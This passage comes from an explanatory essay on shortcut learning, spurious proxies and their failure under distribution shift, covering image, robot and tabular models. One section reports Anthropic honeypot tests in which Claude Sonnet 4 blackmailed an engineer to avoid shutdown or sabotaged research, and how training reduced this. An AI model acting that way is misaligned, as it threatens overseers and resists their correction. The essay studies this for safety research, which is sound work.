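Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data reduce reliance on the background, but that more data alone does not. The gap in percentage points supports these conclusions, but the ratio of error rates hardly changes. The largest model makes about half as many errors as the smallest in both groups, and a hard background still nearly doubles its error rate. Larger models are clearly better at recognising animals, but the table doesn't show whether they depend less on the background. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold on a measure that accounts for each model's accuracy on the easy photographs.

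Models trained only on ImageNet had smaller gaps, between 7.7 and 20.3 points. Wang and colleagues infer that web-scale data contains proxies of its own. But they chose the photographs using a CLIP model's errors, which makes the test harder for that model and probably for similar models, and so biases the comparison in favor of the ImageNet models.

Background may also explain less of the gap than the design suggests. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers cropped the photographs to the animal and turned the rest grey. Gaps of about 10 and 6 points remained for two of the stronger CLIP models, so the hard photographs must differ in other ways too.

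Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined a CLIP model's individual errors. They hid groups of similar image patches, one group at a time, and measured how much the match with the predicted label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay outside the animal. Such errors made up 6.2% of the total on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones. Far more often, the most important patches lay on the animal, and the model confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

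This count leaves out correct answers that the model reached by using the background. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP identified a water ouzel from the surrounding water. If the same bird stood on grass, the model might use the bird's own features and confuse it with another species, and the method would classify the error as a confusion between similar animals. The count of background-driven errors is therefore a lower bound on the influence of the background.

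Agarwal and colleagues then tested the effect of changing the background by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. One CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop was almost zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

When the researchers also shrank the object, background-driven errors became about twice as common. This fits the role of availability, since a small object gives the model fewer pixels. Larger models did only slightly better. Among models trained on LAION-2B, going from L to bigG raised accuracy on the shrunken objects from 30.1% to 33.5% and lowered the background-driven share of errors from 35.5% to 32.7%.

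*From What to How* (2025) provides the clearest evidence in favour of scale. It searched CLIP for internal components that contributed unexpectedly to a class and found more than 220 failure cases, including misleading visual correlations and words with two meanings, such as "crane". It then measured how reliably each model ranked true pictures of a class above distractors, which included these cases and 50 already known from ImageNet. Larger CLIP models did consistently better. CLIP was also more robust to misleading visual correlations than ordinary linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous words and with text in the picture.

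### Counting what is usually there

Newer tests use pictures that contradict common knowledge. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a language model writes captions for unlikely scenes, such as a small wooden boat in a modern bathroom, and an image generator draws them. Vision-language models then answer questions that test whether they can point out what is odd.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary pictures with versions in which a familiar subject has the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly in 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Most of their wrong answers were the usual number, as if the model had recognised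 a rabbit and answered "two" without counting.

In ordinary photographs, the kind of animal predicts its number of ears very well. The models still had some of the visual information. Disrupting the familiar context, prompting the models to reason, or strengthening their internal attention to the relevant region reduced their errors.

### An orbit model without a law of gravity

Many researchers hope that a model trained to predict sequences will learn the process that produces them. Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometric patterns, and Newton later found a law of force that explained those paths and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network makes a similar step from predicting paths to learning the law behind them.

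A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and had to predict their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

To find out what the network had learned, they used an **inductive-bias probe**. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several. A small dataset leaves most cases open, so the way a model fills them in shows which inputs it treats as alike. The probe compares this with a proposed set of true **states**, such as the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planets, or the arrangement of pieces on a game board. In the simplest version, it works as follows:

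1. Assign each state a random answer, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 example sequences with the answers for their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those examples and record its answers for new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 such datasets, then compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

Two scores summarise the comparisons:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

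A model that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on R-IB and zero on D-IB, so both are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For planets, whose states vary continuously, they use a more general version that compares the model with an **oracle**, a simple learner that receives the true state.

The orbit network did poorly, giving similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. The researchers then trained it further on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

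They next trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. In five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The oracle gave the correct law every time.

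The simulated planets are so light compared with their sun that their masses have almost no effect on their paths, so a network could hardly infer the masses from positions. This could explain an error about mass but not one about distance, which can be read directly from the positions. Vafa and colleagues also repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass and let the network extend trajectories for which it had already received two answers. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

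In the same study, a transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello nearly always proposed legal moves, but its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. An untrained copy of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had not given this network a useful bias towards the true board. Training did improve R-IB for other designs.

Vafa and colleagues found that the models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. The training task requires only the set of legal moves, which does not determine which player has more pieces. When the researchers had a network reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly but still got the legal moves right.

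These results show underspecification, since a network can predict positions or moves very well without learning the rule that would carry over to a new task. They do not identify a particular proxy for gravity. The networks are also small and trained for one domain, so the experiment is stronger evidence that accurate prediction does not imply understanding than that any particular large model lacks understanding.

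### The agent that ran past the coin

While a classifier that relies on a shortcut gives the wrong label, an agent that relies on one can skilfully carry out the wrong task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour to earn more reward, and rewarded it for reaching the coin.

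During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal.

The agent made this mistake less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

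### Robots that act on the picture and ignore the instruction

Vision-language-action models control robots. They take camera images and an instruction in words, and produce movements. Developers build them on top of vision-language models, hoping the robot will understand instructions as well as the underlying model does.

In robot training data, the image often shows which task comes next. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that every model tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, kept a high success rate after the instruction was removed. When given a new instruction in a familiar scene, the models tended to carry out the task they had been trained to do there.

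Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) measured the problem with a crossed test in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. Each experiment has two tasks, A and B, and two visual cues that are irrelevant to how the robot should act.

- **Training:** task A always comes with cue A, and task B with cue B.
- **In-distribution test:** the same pairs.
- **Out-of-distribution test:** the instruction for task A with cue B, and the instruction for task B with cue A.

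The **shortcut rate** is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. In the first experiment, the cue was the camera angle and the robot had to pick up one of two bowls. A trial counted as a shortcut if, when the gripper first closed, it was closer to the wrong bowl. In the second, the cue was a brown or white background and a robot placed a block on a mat to the left or right.

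| Policy | Success, matched cue (camera) | Success, crossed cue (camera) | Shortcut rate (camera) | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, action part not pretrained | 34% | 4% | 17% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% | 100% |

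The camera figures come from the setting with the largest difference between the two angles. π0 and π0.5, Physical Intelligence models much larger than SmolVLA, followed the cue in essentially every crossed trial. All the models in each experiment trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether a model used the shortcut. When Gerigk and colleagues rebuilt SmolVLA around Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model with the best general test scores in their comparison, the rebuilt model had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

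A robot with a shortcut rate of zero can still fail to complete the instructed task. SmolVLA completed it in only 10% of the crossed trials with the camera cue and 5% with the background cue. It usually failed in some way other than taking the shortcut.

In one comparison from the background experiment, broader training overcame a shortcut. Two versions of SmolVLA used the same vision-language model, but in one of them the part that produces movements had already trained on varied robot tasks. That version had a shortcut rate of 0%, against 100% for the other version, where that part started from random values. Such pretraining is not sufficient, since π0 also had it and still relied on the shortcut.

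Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action part's access to the image or the instruction at one layer at a time to see where the cue took effect. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned action towards the task that matched the cue. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this. In the models prone to shortcuts, the correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

Cue strength also mattered on a real robot. SmolVLA learned to place a cup on the left or right, with the cup's colour as the cue. In crossed trials, it never followed the colour and succeeded 77.5% of the time. When the training scenes for one of the tasks also had a blue towel in the background, the shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. With the older vision-language model, the rate rose from 17.5% to 100%. Each condition had a single trained model and 20 trials for each combination, so the smaller differences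 are uncertain.

### Safety training on cases like the test

A similar pattern can appear when developers train a model to behave well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them with **honeypots**, fictional scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to reduce such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three honeypots.

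They first trained it on about 10,000 invented scenarios much like the test, each with a response that refused the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations, so a developer who looked only at the honeypots would have wrongly thought the problem almost solved.

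The researchers then tried a small, quite different dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model itself has no unethical action to take. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the honeypots as with 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and better on the audits.

The first result is consistent with a shortcut, in which good behaviour depends on features that the training scenarios share with the test. It does not prove that the model relied on a proxy, because nobody identified such a feature and showed that changing it brought the misbehaviour back. The training may instead have covered too few situations. Kutasov and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the original misbehaviour. They think that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned earlier from ordinary text, including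 stories about dangerous AIs.

The researchers did find one surface feature that mattered, the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the situation was otherwise the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. The experiment did not examine the models trained on honeypots, so it cannot explain why their improvement failed to carry over.

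Variety with no direct connection to the test also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations that consisted mostly of harmful requests and added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions, without changing the requests. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, a model trained on the expanded conversations improved faster on the honeypots, where an AI does use tools, than a model trained on the original ones.

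## When a proxy carries over to a new environment

Experimenters often break a proxy on purpose, as with the crossed cues that misled the robots. A real move to a new environment may leave the proxy working. At another harbour, the coastal rain model forecasts better with humidity than without it, but inland, humidity makes its forecasts worse. To decide whether to keep a proxy, a developer has to work out whether it will still help after the move. Researchers who study cause and effect have proposed a rule that would make this unnecessary: give the model only the causes of what it predicts.

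### The argument for using only causes

In 2021 Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues illustrated the idea with the altitude and average temperature of towns. Altitude is the cause, because raising a town by a kilometre would cool it by roughly 6 °C, whereas heating it would not raise it. Someone who learns from Austrian towns how temperature falls with altitude can use the same relation in Switzerland, because altitude affects temperature in the same way there.

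Guessing altitude from temperature is less reliable. An Austrian town with an average temperature of 10 °C is more than 100 metres above sea level, as all of Austria is. A Dutch town with the same average is probably close to sea level, because the Netherlands has almost no high ground.

The general argument rests on four premises:

1. Causes produce the answer in the same way in every environment, even when the values of the causes change.
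2. Other correlations depend on circumstances that may change.
3. The model's inputs include every cause.
4. The change in the inputs may be of any kind and any size.

As Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain, a predictor built on the causes then has the smallest worst-case error. In symbols, it is the predictor f that minimises

max_P E_P[(Y − f)²]

where Y is the answer and P runs over all the environments that such changes can produce. The guarantee covers the worst change anyone could make to the inputs. After a milder change, a predictor that also uses proxies may do better.

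### A missing cause

Altitude and latitude both affect temperature, but latitude barely varies within Austria. Someone who applies the Austrian relation between altitude and temperature to Kenya will therefore get the cooling per kilometre about right and the temperatures badly wrong. If the data lack latitude, a model trained on towns in many countries could use the local language as a proxy for it. People speak Swahili mostly near the equator, for example, so the language can help predict a town's temperature without affecting it.

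Zuo and Wang work through a small example of this kind. The answer Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, and the model can observe only C₂. It can also observe a proxy, X, which reflects both:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y

X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In medicine, C₁ might be a hidden state of the body and X a laboratory value that partly reflects it.

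- **With C₂ alone**, the best prediction of Y is C₂. The model misses C₁ and ε_Y, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.
- **With C₂ and X**, the model can add the two inputs, which gives X + C₂ = C₁ + ε_X, a noisy reading of the hidden cause. Half of the reading's variance is noise, so the best guess of C₁ is half the reading. The prediction becomes C₂ + ½(X + C₂), and the mean squared error falls to ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5.

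Here, X rises with C₁ and falls with C₂. The two effects cancel, so X has zero correlation with Y and helps predict Y only in combination with C₂.

Suppose that both models trained in undisturbed conditions and then moved to a new environment. The formulas give these errors:

| Change in the new environment | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 1 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
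| Extra noise in X, variance 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 16 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Extra noise in C₂, variance 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C₁ higher by 2 on average | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Extra noise of variance v in X raises the error of the model that uses it to 1.5 + v/4. Using the proxy increases error once v exceeds 2, when the noise in X has more than three times its original variance. A different laboratory method could add such noise. A change in C₂ doesn't affect the comparison, because the model observes C₂ and can subtract its effect from X.

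The last row shows that predicting from causes is not always the safe choice. When the hidden cause C₁ shifts, the relation between the observed cause C₂ and Y changes too, even though Y still depends on its causes exactly as before. A model that uses only C₂ has no input that reflects the shift, whereas X rises along with C₁ and corrects about half of the error.

In Zuo and Wang's own simulations, the proxy remained useful at higher noise levels. They trained on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed environments, which slightly lowered the weight on X and gave the models with and without X a baseline that was too high wherever C₁ was undisturbed. This error affected the model without X more, so including X made predictions worse only when the added noise had a variance of nearly 4.

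### Judging the proxy before the answers arrive

A developer often has inputs from the new environment, such as a month of readings, before anyone knows the right answers. Zuo and Wang's method uses these inputs to decide whether to keep X. It learns from several training environments how the spread of the inputs and the correlation between them relate to the error with and without each input. Its average error across their simulated test environments was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it.

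The method needs training environments in which something disturbs the proxy. Without them, its error was the same as that of always keeping X. Some changes also look identical from the inputs alone. Extra noise of variance 4 in either the hidden cause C₁ or X itself raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and leaves its covariance with C₂ at −1. Dropping X would raise the error from 2.5 to 6 if the noise is in C₁, but lower it from 2.5 to 2 if the noise is in X. No rule based only on the inputs can choose correctly in both cases. The developer would need other information, for instance that the laboratory had changed its equipment.

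The gains were smaller on real data. The researchers predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements and treated each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had an error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all four measurements. A more flexible method, which let the weight of every measurement vary from day to day, reached 30.37. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only inputs whose relation to the answer is stable across environments, found no such inputs, so it predicted the average, with an error of 47.44.

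### Sixteen tests of the causal rule

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, put the rule to a much larger test. They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one environment. After consulting published research and a medical practitioner, they sorted the inputs for each task. In the task of predicting whether a person has diabetes, the environments were racial groups and there were 25 inputs:

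- Four were **causal**, meaning that they almost certainly affect the answer and the answer is unlikely to affect them. These were education, past smoking, sex and marital status.
- Seventeen were **arguably causal**, a wider set that includes those four and adds inputs such as obesity and diet. These may cause diabetes, but people with diabetes also change what they eat.
- Six were **anti-causal**, or effects of the answer, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

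The researchers trained about 42,000 models and chose the best by accuracy in the training environment. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were at least as accurate as models that used either causal set, within the margin of error, both in the training environment and outside it. The wider causal set similarly matched or beat the narrow one.

Causal inputs also did not reduce the loss of accuracy in a new environment. The loss was significantly larger for the narrow causal set than for all inputs in seven tasks. It was smaller in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model mostly gave the more common answer for everyone and so had little accuracy to lose.

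Five of the tasks had inputs that were effects of the answer. Models trained on these inputs alone did about as well as a constant answer in the training environment, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly elsewhere. Surprisingly, adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy outside the training environment in all five tasks. This can happen because an input can be useless alone but helpful alongside another, as the proxy X is alongside C₂.

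Using software to search for causes did not make the rule work. The software rarely returned any causes, and one algorithm listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Training methods designed to find stable relations did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs.

Some of the differences were small. For diabetes, the plotted results outside the training group lie within about one percentage point of each other. Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a wrongly sorted input could explain the pattern, by removing or adding single inputs and by trying 500 random subsets for each task. The only clear exception was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the new environment improved when the model was not given the skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the student's result,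 so the exception does not support the causal rule either.

### Replies to the test

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory but cast doubt on its assumptions. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, accept the results and examine which inputs had been stable. In the three tasks where using every input had the largest advantage, many of the inputs classed as causal or arguably causal were among those whose relation to the answer changed most. Place of birth and race, for example, were classed as causes of income, but their relation to income changed a great deal between environments. Many inputs outside the causal sets had a relation to the answer that hardly changed.

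Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified some inputs or lacked data on other causes that varied between environments. The test is therefore weak evidence about a model that has all the true causes. But developers rarely have all of them, and people who sort inputs by expert judgement will make the same mistakes as Nastl and Hardt. The rule did badly as practical advice to choose the inputs that experts consider causal.

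Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal rule wins. Their answer is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the cause, r stands for several other inputs, and a and b are fixed. The number s is 1 in training. At s = 1 in the new environment, the model with all the inputs was more accurate, and at s = −1 the model with x alone was.

The equation also gives the value of s below which a model does better without r. Assume that r is independent of x, let V be the variance that r contributes to the answer in training, and let the noise have variance 1. In the new environment, a model that uses every input has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²·V, and a model that uses x alone has an error of 1 + s²·V. The two are equal at s = ½, so dropping r reduces the error only if the relation between r and the answer loses more than half of its strength. At s = −1, the model that uses every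 input has an excess error of 4V, four times that of the model that uses x alone.

Artificial shifts in medical data confirm that a reversal can be this damaging. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments that added a proxy to clinical records and reversed its correlation with the answer in the test environment. When the added correlation was extreme, ordinary models relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two real tasks in which causal methods may prove useful: predicting which pneumonia patients would die if treated outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the record-keeping system.

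A deeper objection, raised by Nastl and Hardt, is that social scientists see little reason to believe causes work the same way everywhere. Smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that causal regularities often hold only within narrow limits. Higher altitude cools the air in every country because the physics is the same, but the effect of schooling on income depends on employers, laws and much else that a table of personal data leaves out.

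### Accuracy on the line

The tables show that proxies often carry over to a new environment, and a broader pattern in image recognition seems to support this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in the training environment against its accuracy in a new one. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. This pattern, in which models that score higher on the in-distribution test also score higher on the out-of-distribution test, is called **accuracy on the line**.

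The researchers first stretched both scales with the probit function, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The table gives R² on the stretched scales. An R² of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
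| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap pictures, pretrained models | Pictures from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap pictures, models trained from scratch | Pictures from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models still lost accuracy on the new data, often a lot, but the loss was predictable and their ranking mostly stayed the same. Training for longer, adding data from the same source or changing settings moved a model along the line but not above it.

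The models that score highest in one environment may be those that depend most on a proxy, in which case they lose the most accuracy where the proxy fails. The rain example shows when this happens. Suppose a series of models follows humidity on a share w of days, picked at random, and the index of rising air on the rest. Using the accuracies from Li's thresholds, each model is right on (77.5 + 12.5w)% of days at the coast, (77.5 + 7.5w)% at the other harbour and (77.5 − 42.5w)% in the valley. For each point of accuracy a model gains at the coast by relying more on humidity, it gains 0.6 of a point at the harbour and loses 3.4 points in the valley. Accuracy in the new environment can therefore rise with accuracy in the old one even when models rely heavily on a proxy, provided that the proxy still works in the new environment.

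Models also differ in general skill. A model that reads the index better would be more accurate in every environment, and these differences can produce a rising line even when some models lose accuracy by relying on a proxy.

### Cases where the line reverses

Miller and colleagues found exceptions, among them Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model has to find breast cancer. The test images come from a hospital that was absent from training, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined this collection in more detail in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

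The researchers started from ten image networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. For each network, they retrained the last layer with ten new seeds and saved the model after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, further passes raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

The trend was slight because these models covered a narrow range of accuracies. The researchers then trained sets of 24 last layers together and penalised them for relying on the same features. The results covered a much wider range of accuracies, which made the pattern clearer. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar hospitals, then fell as accuracy at the familiar ones kept rising.

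Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because of the models they compared. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with similar scores at the training hospitals and very different scores at the new one. The common practice of discarding every model without a top score in the training environment has a similar effect.

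The same researchers found reversals in four of five further datasets. In one, models sorted the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories, and the test abstracts came from a later or earlier period than the training ones. Another was Waterbirds, whose designers deliberately changed the match between bird and background. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common reversals are. A reversal need not be a permanent limit, since methods that build in knowledge of the task have beaten all of the researchers' Camelyon17 models at both the familiar and the new hospitals.

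### What a rising line can test

The reversed cases don't explain why the line rises so often. Harmful proxies may be rare in practice, or the usual benchmarks may seldom include the changes that would expose them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a proxy, and show that the strong rising line disappears under those conditions. The line still appears in most of the leading benchmarks they examined. They conclude that such benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing a proxy, because the proxy remains useful in the test.

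According to *Spawrious* (2023), each type of land use in the satellite training images is more or less common in Africa than in other regions, and a model could exploit this difference. The test images are several years newer but do not reverse the relation, so a model that relied on region would probably keep its advantage on this test, which is one of those with a nearly perfect line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays partly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. This proxy works in any hospital where most patients with the condition already have a tube, but it fails for new patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A developer who tested the model on treated patients from a second hospital would probably see a good result.

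Ordinary benchmarks can still be useful. If the new cameras or later satellite images resemble the places where developers will use a model, a rising line is good evidence that the highest-scoring model will also do best there. A benchmark built to contain a reversal shows that a model can fail, but not that harmful proxies are common, because it doesn't measure how often people will meet such a reversal in use.

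Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the averages hide some real failures. They searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They found such groups in benchmarks where these models do better overall, and some of the groups made up more than half of the test set. This is possible because a model that beats another by ten points on 40% of the cases and loses to it by four points on the other 60% is still ahead by 1.6 points overall.

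Because the method searches for cases that reverse the trend, it would find a few by chance in any large test set. But chance is unlikely to explain groups this large, and the researchers report that the cases within a group share a recognisable meaning. A developer whose users resemble one of these groups would choose the wrong model by trusting the average.

### Useful, weakened and reversed proxies

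Teney and colleagues arrange shifts by size. Small shifts give a rising line, larger ones give no clear trend or a falling line, and the most severe leave every model with low accuracy. They call this ordering informal, and sorting shifts by their effect on the proxy works better than sorting them by size. In the example with the hidden cause, if C₁ rises by four standard deviations, the error is 18 without the proxy and 5.5 with it, so this very large shift makes the proxy more useful.

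The table sorts the sites from the rain example, in which the index has a correlation of 0.55 with rain at every site. The last column gives the change in accuracy at the new site for each point of accuracy that relying on humidity adds at the coast.

| Effect of the shift on the proxy | Correlation of humidity with rain | Example | Change at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still useful | Above 0.55 | Another harbour (0.70) | +0.6 points |
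| Weakened | Between 0 and 0.55 | Inland plain (0.20) | −1.4 points |
| Reversed | Below 0 | Valley (−0.30) | −3.4 points |

A falling line across models shows that a proxy does harm, but not whether the proxy has weakened or reversed, because the line falls in both cases. A weakened proxy still carries some information, so a model could keep it with a smaller weight. A reversed proxy needs a weight of the opposite sign, which nobody can set without answers from the new environment or knowledge of why the relation changed.

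The table does not cover the diversity shift that Ye and colleagues describe, in which the proxy takes a value that never occurred in training, such as an X-ray marker unlike those of either training hospital. The learned relation does not apply to such a value, so the model's answer depends on how it happens to treat unfamiliar input.

A proxy's origin gives some indication of whether it will carry over to a new environment. A proxy that shares a cause with the answer, or is an effect of it, remains useful as long as the process connecting the two stays the same. A proxy that comes from the way people collected the data is the least likely to carry over, because people will usually collect the next dataset differently.

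The category also depends on what the model could use instead. If the company bought a better instrument that raised the index's correlation with rain from 0.55 to 0.75, humidity at the harbour, whose correlation with rain is 0.70, would move from useful to weakened even though the harbour's weather had not changed.

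## How a proxy can be found, and what training can do about it

Humidity may stay useful as a predictor at a new site, weaken or reverse, but this matters only if the model relies on it. Developers can't tell from an ordinary test score whether the model relies on humidity or whether its predictive value has changed. They can learn more from several other tests, but each answers a narrow question and depends on something they already know or suspect.

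### Testing in another environment

The most direct test is to leave a whole environment out of training and score the model on it. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train on three styles, test on the fourth, and repeat with a different style left out. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows this practice for several image collections, and splitting forest plots by location does the same with geographic areas.

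Developers can run this test without guessing which variable is the proxy. But it can expose a proxy only if the relation between the proxy and the label breaks in the environment left out. If the company held out the other harbour, the humidity rule would score 85% and look fine. A large drop in the score doesn't identify the proxy, or even show that there is one, since new lighting, unfamiliar values or noisier labels can also lower the score. If developers keep using the same held-out environment to choose between models, they begin to pick models that suit it, and they need a different environment for the final test.

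A crossed test pairs the proxy with the wrong answer, as the robot experiments did with camera angles and instructions. In Waterbirds, the crossed cases are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If the model's wrong answers follow the proxy, that is strong evidence of a shortcut, because little else has changed. However, the developer has to know the proxy in advance, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of proxies. Ten yes-or-no proxies and a yes-or-no answer give 2,048 combinations, many of which may never occur in the records.

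### Editing an input or retraining

Developers can also change one input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the answer changes. This works well only if the edit leaves the core variable alone. Rubio and colleagues consider adding silence a clean edit for detectors of fake speech, because it does not change the speech. Removing all frequencies below 2 kHz raised the detection cost of every detector they tested. That result is ambiguous, because those frequencies also contain real traces of speech synthesis, and a detector without any shortcut should also do worse without them.

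The relative size of an effect can also mislead. The detector whose cost rose about 66-fold when noise preceded the fake speech went from 0.004 to roughly 0.27. Another detector was trained on altered recordings, some with their silences trimmed, and its cost rose by only 42%, from 0.203 to about 0.29. This second detector relied much less on silence, but it did no better on the edited recordings and far worse on the original ones.

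Weather data add another difficulty because the readings depend on one another. If the company raises the humidity reading to 98% but leaves the dew point (the temperature at which the air would become saturated) unchanged, it creates a combination that cannot occur in real weather. The forecast may then change because the combination is unfamiliar.

Retraining a network on an altered version of the task shows what it could do with different information. Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, and D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's training data. If a network fails to recognise shapes after training on coloured digits but succeeds after training on grey ones, the failure did not come from a lack of capacity.

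Retraining without the proxy produces a different network. If it scores as well, the proxy was dispensable, but the original network may still have used it. If it scores worse, the developer may conclude that the proxy was valuable and put it back. For example, the rain model would lose 12.5 points on the coast without humidity.

### Maps of what drove a prediction

Attribution maps highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to an answer. They can reveal an unsuspected proxy, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray, if the viewer recognizes that the highlighted part has nothing to do with the disease.

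Many proxies are not visible in this way. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan, although clinicians cannot reliably name the features involved. If a model uses sex as a proxy, its map may highlight ordinary tissue.

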